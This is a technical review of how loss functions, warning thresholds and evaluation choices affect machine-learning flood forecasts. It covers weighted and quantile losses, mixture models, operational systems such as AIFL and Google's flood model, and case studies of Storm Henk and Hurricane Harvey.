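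A weight that depends only on the inputs does not make predictions too high on average. It multiplies the loss by the same number whatever the river does next, so the best prediction is still the conditional mean. Weights for individual gauges are of this type, as are Kirschstein and Sun's activity weights, which depend on past discharge. Rahman (2026), in a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, found that models with one fixed loss for many sites represented rivers with regular, moderate flow better than fast-responding ones. To address this, Rahman periodically reassigned the sites' weights during training. In principle, this can improve predictions for fast-responding rivers without introducing an upward bias.

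Baste and colleagues tested a loss that puts extra weight on the largest error:

$$\mathrm{MSE}^{+} = \mathrm{MSE} + 0.2\,\max_t\,(y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2$$

If training takes the maximum over each batch of 256 values, the largest error counts about 52 times as much as any other. That error can be either a missed peak or a false one, which limits the upward bias. If every value in the batch had a 10% chance of a peak of 100, the best prediction would be 25. A factor larger than 0.2 could raise that prediction to 50 at most, because above 50 the false peaks become the largest errors.

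This loss hardly raised the LSTM's response to artificial storms, and it reduced the median NSE on real weather from 0.84 to 0.75. Some of that drop may come from how the loss weights catchments. The team's usual loss divides each catchment's squared errors by the variance of its flow, while the new one starts from the plain mean squared error, which gives rivers with small flows less influence. The paper doesn't report a run with the plain mean squared error alone, nor does it report the new loss's peak errors or false alarms on real weather.

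Baste and colleagues also cite Tanrikulu and colleagues (2024), who used LSTMs and the process-based model LARSIM in Baden-Württemberg, Germany. Giving high flows more weight improved the predicted flood peaks but lowered overall performance. Baste and colleagues don't report the size of either change, so we can't tell from their summary whether the improvement outweighed the loss. The formula above implies this trade-off for uncertain floods, but a network might also fit ordinary flows less well because it uses more of its parameters for floods.

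In *Enhanced LSTM Model for Daily Runoff Prediction*, Man, Yang and colleagues (2023) designed two losses that give more weight to peaks and tested them in the upper Huai River basin in China. Their model reached a mean NSE of 0.873 on floods, but they also added feature extractors to the network, so this score doesn't isolate the effect of the losses. A fairer test would be to train the same model with many losses. In *Evaluating loss functions for extreme streamflow predictions*, Papacharalampous, Marra and colleagues (2026) compare a wide range of losses for hydrological models and report that the choice affects how sensitive a model is to high flows. Greater sensitivity can also bring more false alarms.

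### More warnings or better warnings

In the example with two possible outcomes, weighting changes the predictions but keeps the days in the same order from least to most risky. A prediction of 10 becomes 53, and a prediction of 50 becomes 91. Anyone who knows the weight can reverse the formula and recover the original chance of a peak.

Suppose a flood service warns whenever the predicted flow exceeds 40. Of 1,000 days, 100 have a 50% chance of a peak of 100 and the other 900 have a 10% chance, so about 140 peaks will occur. The table compares a tenfold weight with new information, such as a radar map of the rain. The new information splits the 900 low-risk days into 100 with an 80% chance of a peak and 800 with a 1.25% chance.

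| Model | Warnings | Hits | False alarms | Hit rate | False-alarm ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Squared error | 100 | 50 | 50 | 36% | 50% |
| Tenfold weight on peaks | 1,000 | 140 | 860 | 100% | 86% |
| Squared error with new information | 200 | 130 | 70 | 93% | 35% |

The weighted model catches every peak, but the service could have done that with the original model by lowering its warning level from 40 to 9. Only the new information both raises the hit rate and lowers the false-alarm ratio.

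A real network trained with more weight on floods may do more than relabel days. It may learn to recognize a sign of danger that it would otherwise have missed, such as heavy rain on frozen ground. A study can test for this by comparing hit rates at an equal number of warnings, reporting hits and false alarms at several warning levels, or using a proper score over all days. Hit rates or peak errors alone can't show whether the network has learned such a sign.

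### Losses for tails and for timing

In 2019 Ding and colleagues proposed an "extreme value loss" for networks that output a chance $u$ that the next value will be extreme. If $v$ is 1 for an extreme value and 0 otherwise, and β is the share of normal values in the data, the loss is

$$-\beta\Big(1-\frac{u}{\gamma}\Big)^{\gamma} v\log u \;-\; (1-\beta)\Big(1-\frac{1-u}{\gamma}\Big)^{\gamma}(1-v)\log(1-u)$$

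where γ is a setting based on extreme value theory. If 10% of values are extreme, the factor for an extreme value is 0.9 and the factor for a normal one is 0.1. When the inputs contain no information, these factors exactly cancel the odds, and the best output is 50% for an event with a 10% chance. This is again a form of weighting. The output can rank days by risk, but a flood service should not read it as a probability.

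Qi and Majda (2020) developed a loss for extreme events in turbulent systems. It first turns each series into a distribution that emphasises high values,

$$\tilde{y}_t = \frac{e^{y_t}}{\sum_s e^{y_s}}$$

and then measures the relative entropy between the observed and the predicted distribution, $\sum_t \tilde{y}_t \log(\tilde{y}_t/\tilde{\hat{y}}_t)$. For the series 0, 0, 5, 0, the peak receives 98% of the total, so errors in the calm steps count for little. But the double penalty remains. A flat forecast for this series has a relative entropy of 1.27, while a forecast with the full peak one step late has 4.87. If the timing is uncertain, the best prediction is the average of the possible distributions, which is flat.

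Le Guen and Thome (2019) addressed timing with a loss that has separate terms for shape and time. The shape term uses a smooth version of dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses the time axis to align two series before comparing them. The time term measures how much stretching or compression the alignment needed.

In the earlier example, a one-hour peak of 100 is equally likely in any of five hours. Without the smoothing, predicting a full peak in the wrong hour gives a shape error of zero, because stretching can align the two peaks. The flat prediction of 20 has a squared shape error of 8,000. If the time term grows with the square of the shift, predicting the peak in the middle hour gives the lowest expected loss. That prediction has the correct height, but its timing is wrong four times out of five.

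A loss that allows for timing errors does not help when it is uncertain whether a flood will occur, because stretching the time axis cannot turn a peak into a flat line. If a peak of 100 has a 10% chance of occurring, predicting a height of 10 gives the lowest average shape error, as it does with squared error.

A similar idea worked in 2025, when Subich and colleagues produced a sharper version of GraphCast using a loss that scores the strength of weather patterns separately from how well they line up with the real ones. Another recent approach is to predict several possible futures instead of one. Zhang and colleagues, who proved that the forecast with the lowest expected squared error can be a future that never occurs, took this approach with their method, Dirichlet-Guided Group Forecasting.

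One network learns several distributions, each for a different kind of future, estimates how likely each kind is, and generates whole trajectories from them. Training rewards trajectories for accuracy and for realistic changes over time, and a separate term keeps the distributions from becoming identical. On real-world forecasting benchmarks, which did not test floods, the method reduced over-smoothing and improved accuracy, so sharper forecasts are not always less accurate.

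### Predicting quantiles

The quantile of level τ is the value that the outcome stays below with probability τ. A network learns to predict it with the loss

$$L_\tau(y,q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

For τ = 0.95, the loss for a prediction that is 1 mm too low is 19 times the loss for one that is 1 mm too high. Raising the prediction $q$ slightly reduces the loss by 0.95 per unit for every outcome above $q$ and increases it by 0.05 per unit for every outcome below $q$. The reductions and increases balance when 5% of outcomes lie above $q$. For τ = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error, and the best prediction is the median.

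If a peak of 100 has a 10% chance of occurring and the value is otherwise 0, the median is 0 and the 95% quantile is 100. If the chance is only 4%, both are 0. The 95% quantile therefore includes the whole peak only when its chance exceeds 5%, and is 0 when the chance is lower.

In *QDeepGR4J*, Kapoor and Chandra (2025) trained separate networks for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of daily flow in Australian catchments. The networks take seven days of data and predict three days of flow. One version is an LSTM that receives only weather data. The other also receives quantities from the soil-water store of the conceptual model GR4J, such as how much rain enters and how much water drains out.

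They tested both versions at six gauges near the Queensland coast and counted a flood as predicted if any of the three quantiles exceeded the flood level. The table shows the hit rates, averaged over the gauges.

| Flood level | LSTM | LSTM with GR4J's soil store |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3-year | 31% | 91% |
| 5-year | 0% | 79% |
| 7-year | 0% | 45% |
| 10-year (five gauges) | 0% | 32% |

Both versions use the quantile loss, so the improvement must come from the extra inputs. The quantile loss alone did not help the plain LSTM with larger floods, because even its 95% quantile never reached the 5-year level when a flood of that size occurred.

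GR4J's soil store probably added new information, because it tracks whether months of rain have already filled the soil, which seven days of weather do not show. River LSTMs usually take in about a year of weather, so the store might add much less to them.

This comparison leaves out false alarms. Kapoor and Chandra report that their hybrid sometimes caused them by predicting far too much water, for example on the Herbert River in early 2008, but they don't say how many there were. Their rule would produce many false alarms even with perfectly predicted quantiles, because it triggers a warning whenever the chance of a flood on some day exceeds 5%. If that chance is 6%, the warning for that day is wrong 94% of the time.

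Their interval score gives some indirect evidence. For a range from $L$ to $U$ that should contain 90% of outcomes, the score is the width of the range plus a penalty for any outcome outside it:

$$\mathrm{IS} = (U-L) + 20\,\max(L-y,\,0) + 20\,\max(y-U,\,0)$$

Lower scores are better. For the peak of 100 with a 10% chance, a range from 0 to 100 always scores 100. A range that contains only 0 scores 2,000 when the peak comes and 0 when it doesn't, which averages 200, so the wider range has the better average score.

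Kapoor and Chandra calculated the interval score for five gauges with high runoff in each of seven states and territories. Adding the soil store improved the LSTM's score in six of the seven and the NSE of its median prediction in all seven, which supports a real gain in information. The exception was Queensland, where they ran the flood test. The interval score there improved from 12.15 to 8.05 in the training years but worsened slightly in the test years, from 11.90 to 12.12. Some of the additional hits in Queensland may therefore come from upper limits that are too high, though the two tests may have used different gauges.

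The flood test is also small. At the Herbert River, the two hit rates for the 3-year level are 0.926 and 0.963, which match 25 and 26 hits out of 27. A test period of about 14 years should contain only about five years with a flood of that size, so the 27 cases are probably days or overlapping forecasts of the same few floods.

### Predicting a whole distribution

Three quantiles show only a few points of the distribution. A mixture-density network predicts all of it as a weighted sum of simple distributions:

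$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_k \pi_k(x)\,\phi\big(y;\,\mu_k(x),\,s_k(x)\big)$$

The network outputs a weight $\pi_k$, a centre $\mu_k$ and a width $s_k$ for each part. Training minimises $-\log p(y \mid x)$, so the network learns to assign high probability density to the flows that occur. If a peak of 100 has a 10% chance of occurring, one part can be centred near 0 with a weight of 0.9 and another near 100 with a weight of 0.1. The mean is still 10, but the predicted distribution also gives a 10% chance that the flow will exceed 80.

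Klotz and colleagues applied this method to river LSTMs in 2022. They compared three kinds of mixture with a simpler method that runs the same network many times with random dropout, and the mixtures gave better estimates of uncertainty. A mixture can also reduce the problem of the LSTM's upper limit. Its centres still have a maximum if they come from a linear output layer, but its tails can give some probability to larger floods. That probability is hard to check because such floods are so rare.

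A distribution can also express the risk of a peak without placing it in a single hour. In the five-hour example, the correct forecast for each hour is a 20% chance of 100 and an 80% chance of 0. This forecast includes the full height of the possible flood, whereas the single-value forecast that minimizes squared error is only 20 in every hour.

Separate forecasts for each hour still leave out how the hours are related. If each of the five hours has a 20% chance of a flood, the chance of at least one flood hour ranges from 20%, if either all five hours flood or none do, to 100%, if exactly one floods, as in the example. It is 67% if the hours are independent.

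The same problem affects the warnings in *QDeepGR4J*, which use the highest of three daily quantiles. Suppose each of the three days has a 4% chance of a flood, and at most one of them will flood. Every daily 95% quantile is then below the flood level, so the system rates a flood as unlikely, even though the chance of one within the three days is 12%.

Generating whole trajectories solves this, because a forecaster can count how many contain a flood. A simpler solution is to predict the highest flow of the period instead of the flow at each hour. In the five-hour example, the highest flow is certain to be 100, so even a model trained with squared error predicts the correct height.

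A network can also predict when the event will happen. Doran and Baden (2025), in *Edge Selection for the Effective Use of Piecewise-Constant Distributions*, divide the time until the next event into 128 intervals, and their network outputs a probability for each. The intervals are narrower where waiting times are more common. In the five-hour flood example, such a network could give each hour a 20% chance, and a second output could predict the height.

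One experiment compared a new output distribution for waiting times with a mixture of log-normal distributions, using the same recurrent network for both. The 14 datasets included taxi pickups in New York and posts on Reddit. The new output assigned higher probability density to the actual waiting times on all 14, and on the taxi data the geometric mean of the density was about 230 times as high. But the mean absolute error of the predicted times on the taxi data was almost the same, at 27.50 minutes with the new output and 27.48 with the mixture, and it changed by less than 5% on every dataset.

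A score for single predictions can therefore fail to reflect a large improvement in the predicted distribution. Some of this improvement may have little practical value, because rounding in the records makes some waiting times repeat exactly, and very narrow intervals can capture those repeated values. The datasets did not include floods, and a model has far fewer floods on a river to learn from than taxi rides in a city.

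### A second model trained only on peaks

*A Hybrid Machine Learning Framework for Improved Short-Term Peak-Flow Forecasting* uses one model for ordinary flow and another for peaks. Both use decision trees instead of neural networks. The main model, XGBoost, adds trees one at a time, each correcting the remaining errors. It uses recent rainfall and discharge to predict the flow six hours ahead in 857 catchments of the LamaH-CE dataset.

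The peak model is a random forest, which averages 700 separate trees. Its training data contain only time steps with flows above the 99.9th percentile, and it predicts how far the flow exceeds that threshold. At time steps identified as peaks, the framework adds the two outputs:

$$\hat{y} = \hat{y}_{\text{main}} + 0.95\,\hat{y}_{\text{peak}}$$

Suppose the threshold is 100, the river reaches 130, and the peak model correctly predicts an excess of 30. Adding that 30 to a main-model forecast of 102 gives 132, close to the actual peak, but adding it to a forecast of 125 gives 155, which is far too high.

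The peak model also has few training examples, because twenty years of six-hourly data contain only about 29 steps above the 99.9th percentile at each gauge, many of them from the same floods. Each final branch of a tree returns an average over at least five training samples, so the forest cannot predict an excess larger than the largest in its training data.

The study reports that the combined model detected 87% of high-flow steps and that 13% of its alarms were false. It also gives all four counts, which Kapoor and Chandra do not.

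| | High flow observed | No high flow observed |
|---|---:|---:|
| High flow predicted | 399,497 | 61,716 |
| No high flow predicted | 62,154 | 8,692,729 |

The model predicted high flow at 461,213 steps, almost exactly as often as it occurred (461,651), so it did not reach 87% by predicting high flow too often.

The counts do not show that the peak model helped, though. The observed high flows in the table make up 5% of all time steps, or about 18 days a year. The peak model's training data come from the highest 0.1%, or about nine hours a year. If the framework adds the peak model's output only at steps that extreme, it changes about one in 50 of the high-flow steps, and the main model must account for nearly all of the 87%. A run without the peak model would show whether it helped, but the study does not report one.

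The paper also does not explain how the framework would recognise a peak in advance. It describes changing the forecast at "identified peak indices within the test set". If those peaks were identified from observed discharge, the correction relies on information that a real forecast would not have.

The study compares its results with those of EFAS, which detected only 41% of the high-flow steps and raised more false alarms. EFAS serves mainly large rivers and longer lead times, as the study acknowledges. A forecast that repeats the latest observed flow would be a harder test. It misses the first step of each high-flow period and raises one false alarm just after the period ends. If the periods last $L$ steps on average, its hit rate is $1 - 1/L$ and its false-alarm ratio is $1/L$. With an average length of 7.4 steps, or about 44 hours, it would match the two-model framework's 87% hit rate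 and 13% false-alarm ratio.

High water on larger rivers can easily last that long, so the framework's high scores may depend largely on floods that have already begun. Repeating the latest flow never gives a hit for a peak that fills only one six-hour step, and the study does not report separate scores for such peaks. Its six-hour averages would also flatten a three-hour flood before training begins.

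Its most detailed example is a longer flood, on the river Traisen at Windpassing in Austria on 16 May 2014. The forecast for 06:00 was too low but showed the river rising. The next forecast, issued at 06:00, predicted 435 cubic metres per second for noon, and the river reached 468. It was 7% too low (the paper gives the error as less than 1%), but it predicted most of the steep rise six hours ahead.

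## Operational flood forecasts and individual floods

Most of the tests so far used observed weather and gauges with long records. A flood service must use forecast rainfall and cover rivers that have no gauge or that flow through dams, and someone must decide whether to issue a warning. Any of these can lead to a missed flood, even with a good river model. Operational results can therefore show whether a system is useful, but they rarely show why a predicted peak was too low.

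### Training on past weather, then on weather forecasts

AIFL (Artificial Intelligence for Floods), a global model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, is an ordinary LSTM with 1,024 memory cells. It takes 180 days of weather, the last ten of them forecast, and predicts the mean discharge on each of those ten days. Its inputs are five weather variables, averaged over each catchment, and 203 fixed attributes of the catchment.

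The discharge records come from Caravan, an open collection that combines CAMELS and other river datasets. *AIFL* removed duplicate and doubtful records, which reduced the number of gauges from 22,371 to 18,588. It first trained the network on the years 1980 to 2019 with ERA5-Land, the land version of the ERA5 weather data, and then fine-tuned it on one-day forecasts from the European Centre's physics-based weather model for 2016 to 2019, when only 2,010 gauges had complete records. Fine-tuning lets the network adapt to the typical errors of the forecasts. On the Hokitika River in New Zealand, for example, the weather model forecast too much rain, and the network predicted too much discharge until fine-tuning corrected the error.

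The test covered 2,003 gauges from January 2021 to September 2024. The median NSE was 0.53. The median modified Kling-Gupta efficiency was 0.663, compared with 0.645 for a network trained only on weather forecasts and 0.604 for one trained on a random mixture of both kinds of weather data. Fine-tuning mainly helped where the network had performed very poorly. It raised the mean score from 0.21 to 0.44 but lowered the median slightly. Scores fell by at least 0.1 in 22.7% of catchments and rose by at least that much in 17.7%.

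These scores are close to the best case, because all the weather inputs came from forecasts issued only one day ahead. With ten-day forecasts, the median Kling-Gupta score fell to 0.215, and the median NSE was negative beyond day five. Almost all of the decline came from lower correlation, while the variability of the predictions hardly changed.

The NSE formula from earlier explains the negative scores. If the mean is right, the NSE is $2\alpha r - \alpha^2$, which is negative whenever the correlation $r$ is below $\alpha/2$, or about 0.47 at AIFL's median $\alpha$ of 0.93. A network trained on ten-day forecasts with squared error would learn to predict lower peaks, which would raise its NSE. AIFL learned only from one-day forecasts, so it still predicts tall peaks when given ten-day forecasts, but often on the wrong day.

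### Dams and missing gauges

Downstream of a dam, river flow may not follow rainfall. A half-empty reservoir stores storm runoff that a full one would pass on, and an operator can cause a sudden peak by releasing water on a dry day. Tlhomole, Borgomeo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Operational Streamflow Forecasting in the Limpopo River Basin*, trained LSTMs for 53 gauges in the South African part of a basin with at least 345 dams. Their best network for all the gauges had a median NSE of only 0.109, and at 16 gauges it did worse than using the observed mean as the prediction.

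A separate network was trained for a gauge just below the Hartbeespoort Dam, with added satellite data on how far the reservoir stood below its maximum level. The NSE rose from 0.313 to 0.416. This suggests that missing information about the dam caused some of the error, although it is one comparison at one gauge. The Limpopo basin also presents other difficulties, because many of its rivers run dry for long periods, the rainfall data are uncertain, and the networks read only 30 days of weather.

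Missing gauges limit the tests as well as the forecasts. Few Caravan records continue after 2019, and those that do come mostly from larger catchments. AIFL's test therefore contains relatively few of the small rivers where narrow peaks occur, and it uses daily means, which would flatten many of those peaks anyway.

### Warning thresholds taken from the model's own output

A model that underpredicts peaks can still give good warnings if the flood service compares the model's forecasts with the model's own past output. Suppose the 10-year flood at a gauge is 100 cubic metres per second, and a model predicts every flow at 90% of its true value. In a long simulation with this model, the 10-year flood is 90 cubic metres per second. The table shows four peaks and the warnings that a threshold of 100 or 90 would produce.

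| Observed peak | Predicted peak | 10-year flood? | Warning at 100 | Warning at 90 |
|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| 80 | 72 | No | No | No |
| 95 | 85.5 | No | No | No |
| 105 | 94.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 120 | 108 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The model's own threshold catches both floods without a false alarm, although every predicted peak is 10% too low. This works because the model ranks the floods correctly. If it had predicted only 60 for the flood of 105, any threshold low enough to catch that flood would also have produced false alarms for the peaks of 80 and 95. The method does not correct the predicted heights, so an engineer checking whether the water will overtop a levee still gets a number that is too low.

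To find AIFL's own thresholds, the team ran the model on ERA5-Land weather from 1980 to 2024 and fitted a statistical distribution to the highest simulated flow of each year. At the 10-year and 20-year levels, these thresholds averaged about 90% of those from the gauge records. The team then scored the forecasts in two ways, both of which compared the observed flow with the gauge-record threshold. A warning counted as a hit only if the forecast and observed flows exceeded their respective thresholds on the same day.

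With AIFL's own thresholds, the false-alarm ratio was at most 0.15 for floods up to the 5-year level and zero for rarer ones. With the observed thresholds, it was 0.58 for 1.5-year floods and rose to 1.0 for 50-year floods, meaning every warning at that level was false.

The model can raise this many false alarms and still underestimate floods, because the false-alarm ratio covers only the days on which it predicts a flood, while most of the underprediction occurs on other days. The same-day rule also applies the double penalty to any flood predicted a day late, counting it as both a miss and a false alarm. Even a perfect conditional mean would produce many false alarms. When it is just above the threshold, the river will usually have a more than even chance of staying below the threshold, because the median of river flows is lower than their mean.

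The difference between the two sets of scores is harder to explain. Lowering the model's threshold can only add warnings, so every earlier false alarm remains. Of every 100 warnings at the observed 1.5-year threshold, 58 are false and 42 are hits. For those 58 to make up no more than 15% of all warnings, the lower threshold would have to produce at least 387 warnings, including 329 hits, which would make the detection rate nearly eight times as high. But *AIFL*'s table shows a lower detection rate with the model's own thresholds than with the observed ones.

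The model's thresholds are lower only on average, so gauges where they are higher could explain part of this. An error in the calculation is also possible. The table also shows no hits for floods at or above the 10-year level, and a model that never issues warnings raises no false alarms either. If the table is correct, the paper's conclusion that AIFL detects about a third of 50-year floods must be wrong. Using a model's own thresholds is sound in principle, but these scores are weak evidence that it works for AIFL.

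### Does squared error explain AIFL's low thresholds?

*AIFL* attributes the low bias to training on squared error. This is plausible, but the team did not train the same network with a different loss, so they have not tested the explanation.

AIFL's other scores only partly support the theory. If α = $r$, the median α should be close to the median correlation of 0.81, but it is 0.93. AIFL's predictions therefore vary more in the test years than the theory suggests, although the correlation was probably higher in the training years.

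The change of weather data could also lower the thresholds. During fine-tuning, the network learned to correct for forecasts that contain too much rain in some regions. The team then calculated the thresholds from ERA5-Land, which may lack that excess. If so, the network would still correct for it and simulate floods that are too small. Calculating the thresholds with the network from before fine-tuning would test this. The other causes discussed earlier, such as noisy rainfall data and the LSTM's upper limit, could contribute too.

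Google's global model scored higher than AIFL at 57% of 1,218 shared gauges. It predicts a whole distribution and is trained with a likelihood loss instead of squared error, but it also uses several rainfall datasets, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed to the higher scores. AIFL did better in the smaller catchments.

### Google's global system

Google first ran its flood warnings in India and Bangladesh. According to *Flood forecasting with machine learning models in an operational framework* (2021), they covered 287,000 square kilometres in the 2021 monsoon season and gave hourly information 8 to 48 hours ahead. The paper describes turning forecasts into effective warnings as a separate challenge and stresses the need to send alerts in the local language.

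The later global system uses LSTMs to predict daily discharge up to a week ahead and publishes forecasts for more than 80 countries. Google's researchers evaluated it in 2024. Like the AIFL team, they compared the model with its own thresholds, but they counted a hit if the model and the river crossed their thresholds within two days of each other. They reported results for floods up to the 10-year level.

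*When are AI models ready for deployment?* (Li, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) rescored the published predictions for 5,065 gauges. It applied the same observed thresholds to predicted and observed flows, required both to exceed the threshold on the same day, and added rarer floods. All the scores in the table are for lead time zero, so they include no weather forecast errors.

| Flood size | Missed, Google's rules | False alarms, Google's rules | Missed, stricter rules | False alarms, stricter rules |
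|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10-year | 66% | 68% | 94% | 93% |
| 50-year | 79% | 79% | 95% | 98% |
| 100-year | 86% | 83% | 94% | 99% |

Even under Google's rules, the model missed two thirds of 10-year floods, and two thirds of its warnings at that level were false. Only about 260 of the gauges recorded a 100-year flood, so the results at that level are based on few floods.

The stricter scores imply that Google's model predicts far too much water at some gauges, rather than too little everywhere. Dividing the hit rate by the share of warnings that were correct gives the number of warnings per flood. This is 0.06/0.07, or about 0.9, for 10-year floods and 0.06/0.01, or roughly six given the rounded percentages, for 100-year floods. A model whose peaks were all too low would give fewer warnings than there are floods. Because the team added up the counts from all gauges, a few gauges where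 the model overpredicts could produce most of the false alarms. The test also withheld the gauges from training, which makes large errors in volume more likely.

Using the model's own thresholds removes this kind of error, because the thresholds are higher at a gauge where the model predicts too much. Under Google's rules, there are 0.8 to 1.1 warnings per flood at all three levels. The method also works on rivers without a gauge, where no observed threshold exists. Li and colleagues accept that the method has legitimate uses, but argue that claims about real warnings should be tested against observed floods wherever records exist.

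Their same-day rule is arguably too strict for daily data. *AIFL* points out that weather data follow days in universal time while many gauges follow local time, so the same storm can fall on different dates in the two records. A one-day tolerance would avoid penalizing the model for this mismatch, but a two-day tolerance is too generous for a small river that floods for three hours. Requiring the same day reduced the median F1 score, which combines the hit rate and the share of correct warnings, from about 0.42 to under 0.20 for 5-year floods.

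Li and colleagues also found that Google's model still beat GloFAS, the European global flood system, with either choice of thresholds. They do not think this shows that the model is ready for use, because many countries have local models that are more accurate than GloFAS.

Google has since replaced the model. Google Research's *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally* reports that the number of training gauges grew from 5,680 to nearly 16,000. The new version also receives rainfall and temperature forecasts from GraphCast. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version with and without this input at about 1,200 gauges. For forecasts seven days ahead, the GraphCast input raised the median NSE from 0.50 to 0.64 at gauges with training data, and from 0.37 to 0.48 at gauges without.

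GraphCast's forecasts improved the correlation but reduced the variability of the predicted discharge. Cohen and colleagues link the reduced variability to training weather models on squared error, which smooths their forecasts. Google's river model uses a different loss, so smoothed rainfall forecasts can flatten a flood forecast even if the river model's own loss does not. The team also scores only the mean of the predicted distribution, which flattens uncertain peaks further. They do not report peak errors, hits or false alarms, so their results do not show whether the new version warns of floods better than the old one.

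### Flash floods as a yes-or-no forecast

Google uses a separate model for flash floods, described in slides published by CIROH (2026), an American research institute for hydrology. The model predicts the probability of a flood somewhere in a region the next day, rather than discharge. Its inputs are the past week's weather, the next day's weather forecast and features of the region. It learns from floods reported in the news, so it can cover towns where no gauge has ever measured a flash flood. In March 2026, Google Research's *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* announced forecasts of this kind for urban areas, up to 24 hours ahead.

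Forecasting a single probability of flooding for a whole day avoids the problem of uncertain timing. Predicting the day's highest flow would too, but the decision to warn requires a probability. Suppose closing a road and moving people costs 1 million euros and prevents 20 million euros of damage if the flood comes. Acting then saves money on average whenever the chance of a flood is above 5%, even if a flood is unlikely. However, the forecast does not include how high the water will rise, and the model's training labels depend on which floods journalists report.

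### Storm Henk in Belgium, January 2024

Examining one flood closely can sometimes show which part of a forecast failed. *AIFL* examines a flood at Straimont in Belgium, where the river peaked at 56.5 cubic metres per second on 3 January 2024. This was a winter flood from a large storm system, not a flash flood, but the catchment, at 182 square kilometres, is small enough for the timing and amount of rain to matter.

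The forecast issued on 27 December, a week before the peak, missed the flood because the rainfall forecast was wrong. It contained very little rain at first and then a burst that came too late, so the river model received far too little rain as input to produce the flood. From the following day, the forecasts showed a clear flood, with a peak of about 50 cubic metres per second at first and 60 to 80 later. One day ahead, the model predicted a peak of 55.5, which was almost exactly right.

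The model then predicted about 70 cubic metres per second for 4 January, when the river had already fallen to 53. It lowered the flow too slowly and predicted another peak that did not occur. The case study does not compare forecast and observed rain for that day, so the error could have come from either the weather forecast or the river model. Running the river model again with the observed rain would help identify the source. If the false peak disappeared, the rainfall forecast was the cause.

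The flood also shows how a model's own thresholds can mislead. At Straimont, AIFL's 20-year threshold was about 30% below the observed one. The observed peak reached the model's 20-year threshold but was only near the 5-year level in the gauge record. The paper's conclusion cites the case as a successful warning of a 20-year flood. Using the model's own thresholds corrects for a low bias only if the forecasts have the same bias as the long simulation, and here the one-day forecast was almost unbiased. The simulation used ERA5-Land, while the forecast used the weather model's rain. The difference in bias is consistent with the change of weather data having lowered the thresholds, though one flood cannot establish this.

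### Hurricane Harvey in Houston, August 2017

*High Temporal Resolution Rainfall Runoff Modelling Using Long-Short-Term-Memory (LSTM) Networks* (Li, Kiaghadi and Dawson, 2020) compared an LSTM with GSSHA, a physics-based model, on Brays Bayou, a river that drains 329 square kilometres of Houston. Both models simulated discharge every 15 minutes from rain gauge measurements, not weather forecasts. The LSTM's training data, from 2007 to 2015, included no flood as large as Hurricane Harvey's, which exceeded 900 cubic metres per second.

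The LSTM's predicted peak was 15.6% too low, and GSSHA's was 82.0% too high. The LSTM's result is good even without that comparison, because it predicted most of the peak of a flood beyond its training range, at a fine time step. An LSTM trained on one river therefore does not always fail on a record flood.

The comparison with GSSHA is much less informative. The researchers calibrated GSSHA on a single event that peaked at about 83 cubic metres per second, less than a tenth of Harvey's peak, and adjusted only the roughness of the river channels. They also left out the part of GSSHA that simulates water soaking into the ground, and this omission alone could produce too much runoff. They suggest that calibrating on a larger event and including the soil component might improve the results, but each run took too long for extensive calibration. The 82% error from this setup therefore does not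 show how physics-based models in general handle extreme floods. In a moderate event in December 2017, GSSHA had a slightly higher NSE than the LSTM (0.77 against 0.71).

The LSTM's result also depended on its inputs. The version with the small error used the ten rain gauges that had predicted the river best in training. A version using all 153 gauges in the area fitted the training years more closely but did much worse on Harvey. Its NSE for all of 2017 was 0.67, compared with 0.94 for the ten-gauge version. With Harvey excluded, the scores were 0.86 and 0.91. Both versions used the same loss function, so the larger error probably came from overfitting to irrelevant gauges.

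Even the remaining 15.6% has several possible causes. Harvey brought so much rain that water spilled over from one catchment into another, which neither model could represent. The LSTM also had to extrapolate, and the discharge measured at the height of such a flood is uncertain. Researchers would have to change one factor at a time and keep the rest of the simulation the same to find out how much each contributed.
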